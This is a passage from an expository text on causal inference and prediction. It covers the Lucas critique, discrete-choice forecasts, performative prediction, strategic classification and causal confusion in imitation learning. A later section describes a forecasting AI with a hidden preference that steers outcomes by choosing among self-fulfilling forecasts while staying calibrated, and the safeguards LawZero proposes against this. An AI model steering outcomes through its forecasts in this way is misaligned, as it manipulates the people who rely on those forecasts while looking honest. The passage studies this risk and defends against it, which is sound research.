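Forecasts of gene activity can also score well without using any information about which gene the experimenters perturbed. *Systema*, an evaluation framework, reports that the average activity of perturbed cells predicted the effects of new perturbations about as well as established models did across ten datasets. Suppose most perturbations put cells under similar stress, and this shared response makes up 80% of the squared change in activity. Predicting the average then removes 80% of the error, so a model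 with the correct mechanisms could improve only on the remaining 20%.

The appropriate score depends on the goal. To find the genes with the strongest effects on C, the simple comparison of averages may be enough. But suppose somebody knocks down A while a drug holds B at its normal level. The correct network in the table predicts that C will stay the same, and the wrong one predicts that C will fall by 2. Experiments that knock down one gene at a time never test this prediction, although knowing the mechanisms would matter most here.

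## Whether mechanisms stay fixed when people respond

The case for causal models assumes that an action changes one mechanism and leaves the rest alone. This assumption can fail when the action is a new policy, because people react to announcements and to what they have come to expect, so the policy can change how they respond to many other things. A yeast cell, by contrast, does not behave differently because a biologist has announced which gene she will delete next. Economists have argued about this assumption for decades and have tested some of the proposed remedies on real policies.

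### Lucas's critique

By the early 1970s, the main statistical models of the economy implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. In past data, unemployment had been low when inflation was high, a relation known as the Phillips curve. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such models could not predict the effects of a new policy, even if they forecast the next few quarters well.

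His example uses output, which is high when unemployment is low. Each seller sees the price of her own goods but not the general price level. If her price rises, either demand for her goods has grown and she should produce more, or all prices are rising and she should not. She can't tell which, so she produces a little more. Output therefore rises above its trend when inflation is higher than sellers expected:

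output above trend = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose s is 0.5 and inflation has varied around 2%, which is the rate sellers expect. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist who fits a line to the records finds that output above trend equals 0.5 × inflation − 1, and predicts that permanent inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above trend. But once sellers expect 6%, output returns to its trend. A line fitted to the new data would be 0.5 × inflation − 3.

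A single unexpected year of 6% inflation would have raised output by 2%, so the error does not come from mistaking correlation for causation. Even a central bank that had measured this effect by setting inflation at random each year would have been wrong about the permanent policy.

The slope s can change too. In Lucas's model, it is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices between markets and σ² is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. If the two variances are equal, this fraction is 1/2. If a new policy then triples σ², sellers attribute more of any price rise to general inflation, and the fraction falls to 1/4.

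Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be for an investment tax credit. The standard calculation treated every change in the credit as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to end soon will hurry to use it. If the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, switching it on has about 4.5 times the effect the standard calculation predicts. Lucas thought the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller if firms adjust slowly.

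Forecasters avoided much of the problem by refitting their equations often, and Lucas accepted that this usually works for short-term forecasts. But refitting cannot show in advance what a new policy will do. Lucas noted that the fitted curves had roughly predicted the start of the inflation then under way, but not that the curves themselves would then shift. Keynesian economists later disputed how much of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s his critique could explain.

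The critique is an argument for a different causal model. The equation that includes expected inflation holds under both policies, but the fitted line, like Haavelmo's relation between throttle and speed, holds only as long as other conditions stay the same. Lucas proposed treating a policy as a rule and working out how people's decisions depend on it. This requires people to know the rule, so he concluded that governments should announce their rules if they want to predict how citizens will respond. He thought no model could predict responses to arbitrary, unannounced actions.

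### Forecasts from people's choices

Economists call a model structural if it derives people's behaviour from what they want and what options they have. They hope that a new policy will change the options but not the wants. Two forecasts, one of railway passengers and one of school attendance, tested whether this holds.

In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002), Daniel McFadden describes his forecast for BART, an electric railway being built around San Francisco in the early 1970s. Planners then relied mainly on gravity models, which estimate travel between two districts from their sizes and the travel time between them. These models were of little use for predicting the effect of a new railway. McFadden's team instead surveyed individual commuters before BART opened and estimated how features such as cost and waiting time affected their choices.

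In a model of this kind, each option has a score V that depends on its features. The probability that a commuter chooses an option is its e^V divided by the sum of e^V over all the options. If driving has a score of 1 and the bus has a score of 0, then 73% of commuters drive. If we add a train with a score of −1, 67% drive, 24% take the bus and 9% take the train. We need to know the train's features, but we don't need data on train passengers. This gets around one of the limits Richens and Everitt noted, which is that an old model has no mechanism for something that didn't exist when its data were collected.

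| Journeys to work | Predicted share | Actual share in 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Shared car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of journeys to work. According to ACCESS Magazine, BART's own early forecast for all journeys in 1975 was 258,500 riders, but the actual number was 131,400.

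McFadden admits that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how willing people would be to walk to public transport and how many would take the bus once BART was running. The forecast for BART was wrong by only 0.1 percentage points, but the forecasts for the bus and for driving alone were wrong by 2.7 and 4.1 points, so the accuracy of the BART figure was partly luck. The form of the model may also have contributed to the overestimate of bus passengers. In the example above, the new train takes the same share of drivers and bus passengers, 9% of each. If BART's passengers came mostly from buses, a model with this property would predict too many bus passengers.

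McCarthy (1982) tested the mechanism more directly by fitting models to commuters' choices before and after BART opened. The coefficients of the earlier model carried over to the later period, so people seem to have weighed the features of each option much as before.

BART was a fairly easy test, because commuters can see today's fares and timetables and have little need to guess at future policy. Decisions about having children and sending them to school depend far more on expectations. In 1997, Mexico's PROGRESA programme began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school. As an experiment, it introduced the payments in 320 randomly chosen villages and withheld them in another 186. Families received an average of about 55 US dollars a month, about a quarter of their income.

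Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, modeled how parents decide whether to send their children to school. They estimated the model using only families who had not received a school subsidy, then predicted what the subsidy would do. They could do this because a child who goes to school gives up a wage, so they could use differences in wages to estimate how parents would respond to a subsidy.

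For example, suppose a family has 100 pesos a week without the child's earnings, the child could earn 30, and the subsidy is 10. The family has 110 pesos if the child goes to school and 130 if the child works. A family with no subsidy, an income of 110 and a possible child wage of 20 has the same choice. We can therefore predict the subsidised family's behaviour from that of unsubsidised families like this one, as long as the families are otherwise similar and parents don't care where the money comes from. Todd and Wolpin's model is much more detailed, but it relies on the same variation in wages.

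They report that the predicted effects closely matched those in the experiment. They also used the model to find a different payment schedule that should increase schooling more at a similar cost, which they could not have found from the experiment alone.

Lucas's critique suggests one way this test could have gone wrong. If families in the other villages had expected to receive the subsidy later, they might already have changed their behaviour. Todd and Wolpin assume these families did not expect it, since the programme's staff took care not to tell them about it. The model also fits the 1998 data about as well as the 1997 data, which came from before the payments began. In *Education Choices in Mexico*, Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010) fitted a different model that also used data from subsidised families, so they could allow for parents who treat a subsidy differently from a child's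 wages. According to Todd and Wolpin, that model gave mixed evidence about whether families had anticipated the programme.

Structural models have not always predicted better than simpler ones. Todd and Wolpin mention a study in which a structural model predicted workers' response to a retirement bonus better than a standard statistical model did. In another study, of young men's occupations, the structural model forecast white-collar employment better but blue-collar employment worse.

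### Predictions that guide treatment

People may also respond to the predictor variable itself. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a 1990s project that used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the models learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, but it arose because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

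Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 20% if they don't, while 10% of other patients die with ordinary care. If all the patients with asthma get intensive care, the records show a death rate of 5% for them and 10% for the others. If a hospital predicted risk from these records and sent the lowest-risk patients home, it would start with those who have asthma, and their death rate would rise to 20% or more.

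Limiting the model to causes of death would not prevent this mistake, because asthma is a cause. The hospital has changed the mechanism that links asthma to treatment. The death rate for a given combination of asthma and treatment may well stay the same, so the model needs to include the treatment. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that they couldn't see.

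A harmful model can also appear accurate after doctors start to use it, as Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues show in *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2025). In an invented example, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive with treatment, compared with 60% of an equally large group with slow-growing tumours. A model correctly predicts that the patients with fast-growing tumours will do worse. Doctors stop treating them because they decide treatment is futile, and their survival rate falls to 20%.

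By a common measure, the model has improved. The chance that it gave a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died has risen from 60% to 71%, counting ties as half. Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal a problem, since the model predicted 40% survival and only 20% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model whose predicted rates are correct both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has not changed any outcomes.

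Refitting the model to the new data would only change its prediction from 40% to 20%. The new prediction would be correct, but doctors who relied on it would keep withholding a treatment that would save one in five of these patients.

### Refitting when forecasts change outcomes

Performative prediction is prediction that changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, which makes the applicant more likely to default. In the paper, D(θ) is the distribution of the data when people use a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it has the smallest possible error on the data that its use produces, so refitting it to that data does not change it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is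 measured on the data that its own use produces.

Suppose that publishing a forecast t leads to an average outcome of 1 + 0.5t. If the forecaster starts at 0 and refits to the average outcome each time, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. They approach 2, which is stable because a forecast of 2 leads to an average outcome of 2. If the average outcome is 1 + 1.5t instead, the forecasts are 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on, and they grow without limit. A forecast of −2 would come true, but refitting from any other starting forecast moves away from it.

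Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result, with three conditions:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ as the parameters change.
- The loss is β-jointly smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data.
- The response is ε-sensitive, meaning that changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by an average distance of at most ε.

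If ε is less than γ/β, refitting converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that the slope of the response is below 1. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives the same condition for a forecaster who repeatedly updates a probability.

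*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any of the three conditions fails. Suppose all drivers take a certain road if the forecast probability of a traffic jam is below 1/2, and all avoid it otherwise. The refitted forecasts will then alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

When responses are weak enough, retraining can replace causal knowledge, because the forecaster doesn't need to know why outcomes depend on the forecast. Retraining can even handle deliberate manipulation. In the earlier example with a low cost of manipulation (c = 0.1), an agent raised E by 5 to get a higher forecast, and the error of the all-variable predictor rose from 0.5 to 6.75. If everyone does this, refitting changes the forecast to (C + E − 5)/2 and brings the error back to 0.5, half that of the causal predictor. The new forecast is stable because the weight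 on E is still 1/2, so people keep raising E by 5. Retraining works less well when the cost of manipulation differs between people, because E then becomes a noisier sign of Y.

Retraining still requires something to stay fixed. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same data distribution. Lucas's sellers violate this assumption, because their response to 6% inflation depends on what they have come to expect. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that performative prediction assumes people's behaviour changes smoothly with the model, without describing what they want.

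Each retraining is also an intervention, because the forecaster deploys a new model and observes the results. Perdomo and colleagues note that D(θ) can be read as the distribution after an intervention that sets the model's parameters. A forecaster who knows that the response is a straight line can learn more from these interventions than by refitting. If forecasts of 0 and 1 lead to outcomes of 1 and 2.5, a forecast of t must lead to an outcome of 1 + 1.5t, so the forecast that would come true is −2. Refitting would never reach that forecast, even though two observations are enough to calculate it.

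A stable model does not always have the lowest error. In an example based on one from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.25(f − 0.5) when the forecast is f. The stable forecast is 0.633, which matches the probability it produces and has an expected squared error of 0.232. A forecast of 0.7 produces a probability of 0.65, so it is wrong, but it has the lowest expected squared error, 0.230. The error is slightly lower because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more predictable.

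Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when responses are weak and the loss meets certain conditions. With stronger responses, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can converge to the worst model available. Suppose a forecast f makes the probability of heads 0.5 + 0.8(f − 0.5). Retraining leads to a forecast of 0.5, which has an expected squared error of 0.25, the highest of any forecast. A forecast of 1 would make heads 90% likely and reduce the error to 0.1. The difference matters even more if an AI system can choose among several forecasts that would each come true.

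### Rewarding improvement

The refitted forecast (C + E − 5)/2 is accurate, but people waste effort under it. Each person spends effort valued at 1.25 to raise E by 5 and gains nothing, because the forecast subtracts the 5. Anyone who stopped would get a lower forecast than everyone else. An institution that wants people to improve Y has to reward something else.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) calls a response to a decision rule improvement if it raises the true outcome, and gaming if it raises only the prediction. It gives the example of a company that hires programmers partly based on their contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people more skilled, rewarding it leads to improvement. If skilled people contribute more but contributing doesn't build skill, the reward produces more contributions without making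 anyone more skilled. Past records of contributions and skill could look the same in both cases.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing good incentives requires causal inference. Suppose a procedure takes the joint distribution of the variables and how hard each one is to change, and either finds a rule that leads people to improve a target variable or correctly reports that none exists. We could then learn which way the arrow between two connected variables A and B points by making B the target and A the only variable that people can change. A causes B if the procedure finds a rule, and B causes A if it doesn't. Repeating this for every connected pair gives the direction of every arrow. The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change in the cause raises the average of the effect.

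Undisturbed data cannot generally determine the directions of the arrows in a causal graph, so the procedure must get causal knowledge from another source. As with Richens and Everitt's theorem, the full graph can be inferred only from success at many different tasks. An institution with a single rule needs to know only the causal relations that matter for that rule, and it might choose a good rule by luck.

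A rule can create good incentives even if it uses variables that don't cause the outcome. Another example from Miller and colleagues has the same equations as the C, Y, E model. Suppose raising E alone by one unit takes 1 unit of effort, but raising C and E together by one unit each takes only 1/2, perhaps because a programmer who has taken a course finds it easier to contribute. A rule that rewards only E will then lead people to raise C as well, which raises Y by one unit. The designer therefore has to understand both the causal graph and how much effort each change takes.

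*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes later methods for obtaining the causal knowledge. Some vary the rule over time and observe what happens, while others use the published rules as instrumental variables. If the company changes the weight it gives to contributions for reasons unrelated to applicants' skill, it can see whether skill changes along with contributions.

### Mechanisms that cannot change alone

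The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects more generally that causal mechanisms cannot always be changed one at a time. One of her examples is a carburettor, the part of an older engine that mixes fuel with air. Several causal relations inside it depend on the shape of the same chamber, so reshaping the chamber to alter one relation alters others too. These relations are still causal, so Cartwright concludes that a relation does not have to be separately changeable to be causal.

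In Lucas's example too, the slope s depends on σ², the variance of unexpected inflation, which the government's policy affects. The government therefore can't make inflation more variable without also changing how strongly output responds to it. This dependence violates Janzing and Schölkopf's postulate that mechanisms share no information, because knowing how inflation behaves helps us calculate how sellers respond to it.

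Defenders of separate mechanisms, including Woodward, reply that two relations that cannot change separately do not represent distinct mechanisms, so we should look for a better description. For the carburettor, a better description would include the shape of the chamber as a variable. For Lucas's example, it would include the method sellers use to work out the general price level from their own prices, because that method does not change when σ² does.

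This reply could make the assumption untestable if we blame every failure on a poor choice of variables. Jørgensen and colleagues warn of a similar circularity and suggest that scientists usually avoid it by using experimental protocols and background knowledge to restrict which actions count. The structural forecasts avoided it too. McFadden made his forecast before BART opened, and Todd and Wolpin estimated their model without data on subsidised families, so people's behaviour could have proved either model wrong.

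Even a good structural model may describe a mechanism that later changes. McFadden observes that people's choices depend on their perceptions, which are sensitive to context and sometimes volatile, especially when the options are unfamiliar. New policies often create such options.

The need for better variables also limits what Bengio's prior can achieve. If all the data come from a period when sellers expected 2% inflation, the model with expectations and the fitted line make the same predictions for that period. The fitted line has a shorter description, so a description-length prior favours it. Extra weight for causal hypotheses doesn't change this, because a model in which inflation directly raises output is also causal. To prefer the model with expectations, a learner needs data from more than one policy or other evidence of what people expect, such as surveys or what they write.

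## When the prediction is itself the intervention

A forecast can change how people behave, and an AI system's output can also mislead the system itself. A model trained on records of people learns what their actions indicate about the world, but its own actions don't indicate the same things, because it may lack the information those people had.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it. If it is trained on records of an expert at work, it can also act by predicting what the expert would do next and then doing it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can go wrong even if the model predicts the expert as well as possible.

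In their example, a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show only which box the expert opened and what was in it. A model trained on these records correctly learns that the expert opens box A half the time and always finds the prize.

Now the model acts in the expert's place. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say A. Before it sees the contents, it predicts a prize with probability 1, because in the records an opened box always held the prize. By Bayes' rule,

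P(prize in A | A opened) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens A when the prize is in A and when it is in B. They don't apply to the model, whose choice has nothing to do with the prize. If we treat the choice as an intervention, we delete the mechanism by which the expert chose a box and leave the prize's location at its prior probability:

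P(prize in A | do(open A)) = P(prize in A) = 0.5

The model can still learn from what it finds, since a frog in A means the prize is in B, but it can't learn anything from having chosen A. Ortega and colleagues compare this to how the brain keeps track of its own movements, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

The repair requires knowing the causal graph. If opening a box made the prize appear there, the expert's records would look the same, and a prediction of 1 would be correct. Finding a single frog would be enough to tell which graph is right, but the expert never finds one.

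The error can grow over many actions. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a slot machine has five arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates the expert without knowing the best arm starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best. The table shows the probability it should give to the first arm it pulls being the best, depending on how it treats its own choice.

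| Result of the first pull | Choice treated as evidence | Choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| pays out | 82% | 43% |
| pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

In the first column, the model's probability that an arm is best rises even when a pull of that arm fails. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, while a pull is only three times as likely to fail if the arm isn't the best. Each failed pull therefore doubles the odds that the arm is best, relative to any other arm. In three simulated runs of 20 pulls each, a model of this kind settled on a wrong arm twice. A model that treated its choices as interventions was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

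When a language model writes, its earlier words are its actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) describes a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and repeats the claim. A larger model trained on more of the same data would have the same problem, because the original model already predicted people's text correctly.

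The problem is small when the surroundings reveal what the expert knew, as they would if the boxes were made of glass. According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022), the problem is large when the expert's actions reveal much more about the hidden facts than the environment's responses do.

### Training on the model's own actions

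Ortega and colleagues propose a form of training in which the model acts and an expert comments. The model opens a box, and the training scores its prediction of the contents against what is inside. Half the boxes it opens contain frogs, so it learns to predict a prize with probability 0.5. The expert also says which box they would have opened, and the training rewards the model for having given that box a high probability, even if the model opened a different one. The training treats the model's own choice as fixed from outside, so no adjustment passes back through it. If the prize stays in place for a second round, the model learns to switch boxes after finding a frog.

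Records of only the expert are generally not enough, no matter how many there are. If the model opens A where the expert opened B, the record doesn't show what happens next. Another record in which the expert opened A doesn't help, because the prize may have been in a different place that time. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues called learning from such records an open problem.

Vuorio and colleagues solve part of this problem. They prove that records are enough if there are infinitely many, each is infinitely long, the hidden fact stays the same throughout each record, and the expert keeps trying every action in every situation. A long record of the slot machine shows how often each arm paid out, so a learner can work out the best arm. This doesn't help with the boxes, because the expert never opens the wrong one. Their practical method instead lets the imitator explore and learn to infer the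 hidden fact from how the environment responds. In simulated control tasks, this worked better than plain imitation and didn't need an expert to answer questions.

An action can also be misleading evidence about who is acting. In a card game described by Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first move wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Players who choose at random win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond and half of those they start with a heart, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model trained on these games and told to play like a winner will also start with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always win if it started with a diamond, because it would then play two more.

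Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. The share of games it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to the best strategy in the limit and also removes the delusion in the Maxwell example. They suggest that this may partly explain why AI assistants improve when developers train them further on their own outputs, but they tested the idea only on small models playing simple games.

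### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Imitation can fail even when the model has all the information the expert had. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking for a moment, so the light predicts the driver's next action very well, and the model learns to brake when the light is on. But when the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is hidden from the model during training, it learns to brake based on what is on the road instead.

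The light is an effect of braking, much as temperature is an effect of illness in the hospital model. A hospital may never have faulty thermometers, so using temperature there is a reasonable risk. The driving model, however, always changes what controls the light as soon as it starts driving.

De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in which giving a driving model the car's past positions improved its predictions on unseen recordings of human driving. But when the model drove, the car travelled little more than half as far as it did with a model that lacked this information, and had about twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied widely. Accuracy on the recordings was therefore a poor guide to how well the model would drive.

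One remedy is to train a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by experiment. Researchers can ask an expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or they can run the network with different subsets and measure how well each performs. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, so researchers have to choose the experiments carefully.

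Later methods need less help or use different information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses models that learn to repeat their previous action, and uses only recordings. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) finds misleading inputs by varying the system's starting state. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to steer the model towards the relevant parts of an image.

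The problem has also appeared in robots that learn from corrections. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps a robot's main model fixed and trains a small module to correct its output, using data from when a human operator takes over. If the main model would move an arm to position 5 and the operator moves it to 7, the right correction is 2. But a module that receives the 5 as an input can cancel it out and try to learn the 7 directly from the camera images. Guo and colleagues prove that the module then has the same learning problem as a model that imitates the operator from scratch, so it gains nothing from the main model.

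Their solution is to withhold the main model's action from the module. When a real robot had to insert a plug into a socket, two hours of human corrections raised its success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. That comparison is with the uncorrected robot, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from withholding the action. Guo and colleagues note that other researchers attribute such failures to models drifting into situations that the recordings don't cover, rather than to causal confusion. Guo and colleagues consider the problem unsolved under either explanation, because each case has so far needed its own fix or burdensome questioning of an expert.

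### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

Even a system that only makes forecasts can affect the world when somebody publishes them. In LawZero's 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues therefore treat every released forecast as a variable set by intervention, as Ortega and colleagues do with a model's actions. Suppose the system is about to publish a high probability of a run on a bank. In past records, analysts who published high forecasts may have seen accounts showing that the bank was insolvent. A model that treated its own forecast like theirs would infer from it that this bank is insolvent too, which is the mistake in the box example. If the forecast counts as an intervention, it can change the system's predictions of what depositors will do, but not its estimate of the state of the accounts before publication.

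The design separates a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, from a Scaffold, which is ordinary code that decides what to release. A forecast q is consistent if it equals the Predictor's estimate on the supposition that the Scaffold releases q:

q = Q(run | do(release q))

Suppose the probability of a bank run is 0.05 after a forecast below 0.5, because depositors stay calm, and 0.95 after any other forecast, because they panic. The forecasts 0.05 and 0.95 are then both consistent, since each matches the probability of a run that follows it. Repeated refitting would reach one or the other depending on the first forecast. Starting at 0.3 leads to 0.05, and starting at 0.6 leads to 0.95.

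Now suppose that the government guarantees deposits if the forecast probability of a bank run is 0.5 or higher. A run has probability 0.1 with the guarantee and 0.9 without it. No forecast can match the probability that results from it, because that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1 when the forecast reaches 0.5. If the probability fell steeply but continuously as the forecast rose, the two would be equal at some point near 0.5.

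In both cases the Scaffold chooses the forecast, using explicit criteria that people can audit. One criterion Bengio and colleagues allow is to prefer the consistent forecast with the lower predicted harm. In the first case, that forecast is 0.05. If no forecast is consistent, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest. In the second case that is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 because releasing it makes the probability of a run 0.1. A forecast of 0.49 would be wrong by only 0.41, but it would make a run 90% likely. The rule for choosing a forecast can therefore matter far more to the bank than the forecast's accuracy.

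The Scaffold can also withhold a forecast if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with not releasing it. If the probability of a run without any forecast is 0.2, releasing a forecast of 0.95 in the first case would multiply the odds of a run by 76, while releasing 0.05 would lower them. The same rule could suppress a correct warning that savers would want to hear. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding a forecast is the safer default, and say that situations in which withholding it is risky need a separate analysis.

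### Keeping the choice out of the Predictor

If several forecasts would each come true if made, a Predictor with a hidden preference could choose among them without being inaccurate. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly on purpose. Bengio and colleagues give a more precise example, in which a marker moves one step left or right at a time. If the forecast probability of a step to the right is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true probability. Over 100 steps, a system that always forecasts 3/4 will move the marker about 50 places to the right, and one that always forecasts 1/4 will move it about 50 places to the left, though both are perfectly calibrated.

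The proposed safeguard is never to reward a Predictor in training for the effects of its forecasts. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between versions of it based on how well each version's published forecasts turned out. It can still answer questions about what effects a forecast would have, but no training signal flows back through the released forecast. Developers may include what happened after a forecast as ordinary evidence in the data for a later training run.

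The formal version requires training to treat futures alike if they are indistinguishable under the prior. In the marker example, a Predictor with this symmetry can't steer towards a point ten places to the right from both sides, because it would have to pull just as strongly towards the matching point on the left. It could still steer towards the starting point, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the requirement is hard to test by observing a system's behaviour.

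So far this is a specification with supporting arguments, not a trained system. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the Predictor about interventions by training it on questions drawn from causal graphs and on small artificial cases where forecasts affect outcomes. They have not yet worked out exactly how the formal requirement relates to the simpler rule against rewarding consequences.

### Answering with a range

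The audited criteria let people inspect the choice, but somebody or something still has to make it. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) proposes to remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities. He rejects the simpler idea of reporting the probability that would hold if nobody learned the answer, because that condition fails once somebody reads it. In the bank example, that answer would be 0.2, but publishing it would change the probability to 0.05 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

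His rule starts with the probability of a run if the system gives no answer. It then adds the probability that would result from announcing that value, and keeps adding the probabilities that would result from announcing any part of the set so far, until nothing new appears. The interval version also fills the gaps between values. The final set stays correct even if readers act on only part of it.

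Suppose depositors respond to the midpoint of a range as they would to a single forecast. The table shows the results when the probability without a forecast is 0.2.

| Probability of a run after a forecast below 0.5, and otherwise | Consistent single forecasts | Heitzig's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | none | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The rule always gives an answer, even where no single forecast is consistent, but depositors learn very little from the second interval. Heitzig proves that the rule's interval runs from the probability without a forecast to the probability that repeated refitting from there would reach. The proof assumes that the response rises continuously with the forecast, and that announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside those its individual values would produce.

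A rule that removes the choice between forecasts also rules out choosing the better one. If, in the first case, a run would have a probability of 0.6 without a forecast, the rule would report 0.6 to 0.95, which would make a run 95% likely. LawZero's Scaffold could instead release 0.05 and almost certainly prevent the run. Heitzig offers another version of the rule that includes every consistent forecast, but here it would report 0.05 to 0.95. He accepts that people would have to make a real choice between the versions in advance.

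Heitzig's results are mathematical, and he leaves open how a system could learn what would happen after answers it never gives. LawZero's Predictor faces the same difficulty. To compare forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95, it must estimate how depositors would respond to each, but it can observe the outcome only for the published forecast. Past bank runs can help only if the system can distinguish depositors' responses to the forecasts from their responses to the troubles that prompted those forecasts.

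## Whether language models learn causal structure unprompted

LawZero's Predictor would consider only causal hypotheses. Existing language models have no such restriction, since they are trained mostly to predict the next word of a text. But those texts include reports of experiments, repair logs and explanations of why things happened, so they contain more than passive observations. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore doesn't rule out language models learning causal structure from them, and researchers have had to test whether they do.

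### Learning to experiment from recordings

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a neural network can learn how to run experiments from records of them, as a person might. Their network learned by imitating recordings of an expert program that worked on systems of five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph each time. The program set each variable in turn and observed what happened to the others. It then received the goal of making one variable as large as possible and used its findings to choose the best intervention.

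In the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly, although a common cause could make them correlated. In the test systems, D was the strongest influence on E. The network experimented on these systems as the expert would have, then earned close to the highest possible reward when its goal was to maximise E. Its choices matched the best choices more often than they matched the choices of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. So it had learned a procedure for finding causes that also worked for a causal link absent from its training data. In a version with ten variables, the network could also use a cue to identify the five relevant ones and experiment on only those, even in combinations that the recordings never showed.

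Imitation works here because the expert starts out without knowing the graph. In the earlier example of the prize and the frog, the expert already knew where the prize was, so its records never showed how to find out. Here the recordings include the experiments from which the expert learned everything it knew, so an imitator that knows nothing can follow the same procedure. The imitator must run the experiments, because observing a new system was not enough.

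Explanations can also supply information that the data lack. In another task, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and an agent earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these features. In a confounded version, the rewarded object was always unique in all three, so the rewards did not reveal which feature mattered. Lampinen and colleagues trained some agents to predict explanations that mentioned only shape. When a later test separated the three features, these agents picked the object with the unique shape. Agents trained on explanations about colour or texture followed those features instead, so a wrong explanation would presumably have influenced the agents just as much as a correct one.

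Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the relevant feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then find the third feature by experiment, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar features. The result shows that a good prompt can bring out the ability, but it does not show that the model would experiment sensibly without one.

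### Planetary orbits

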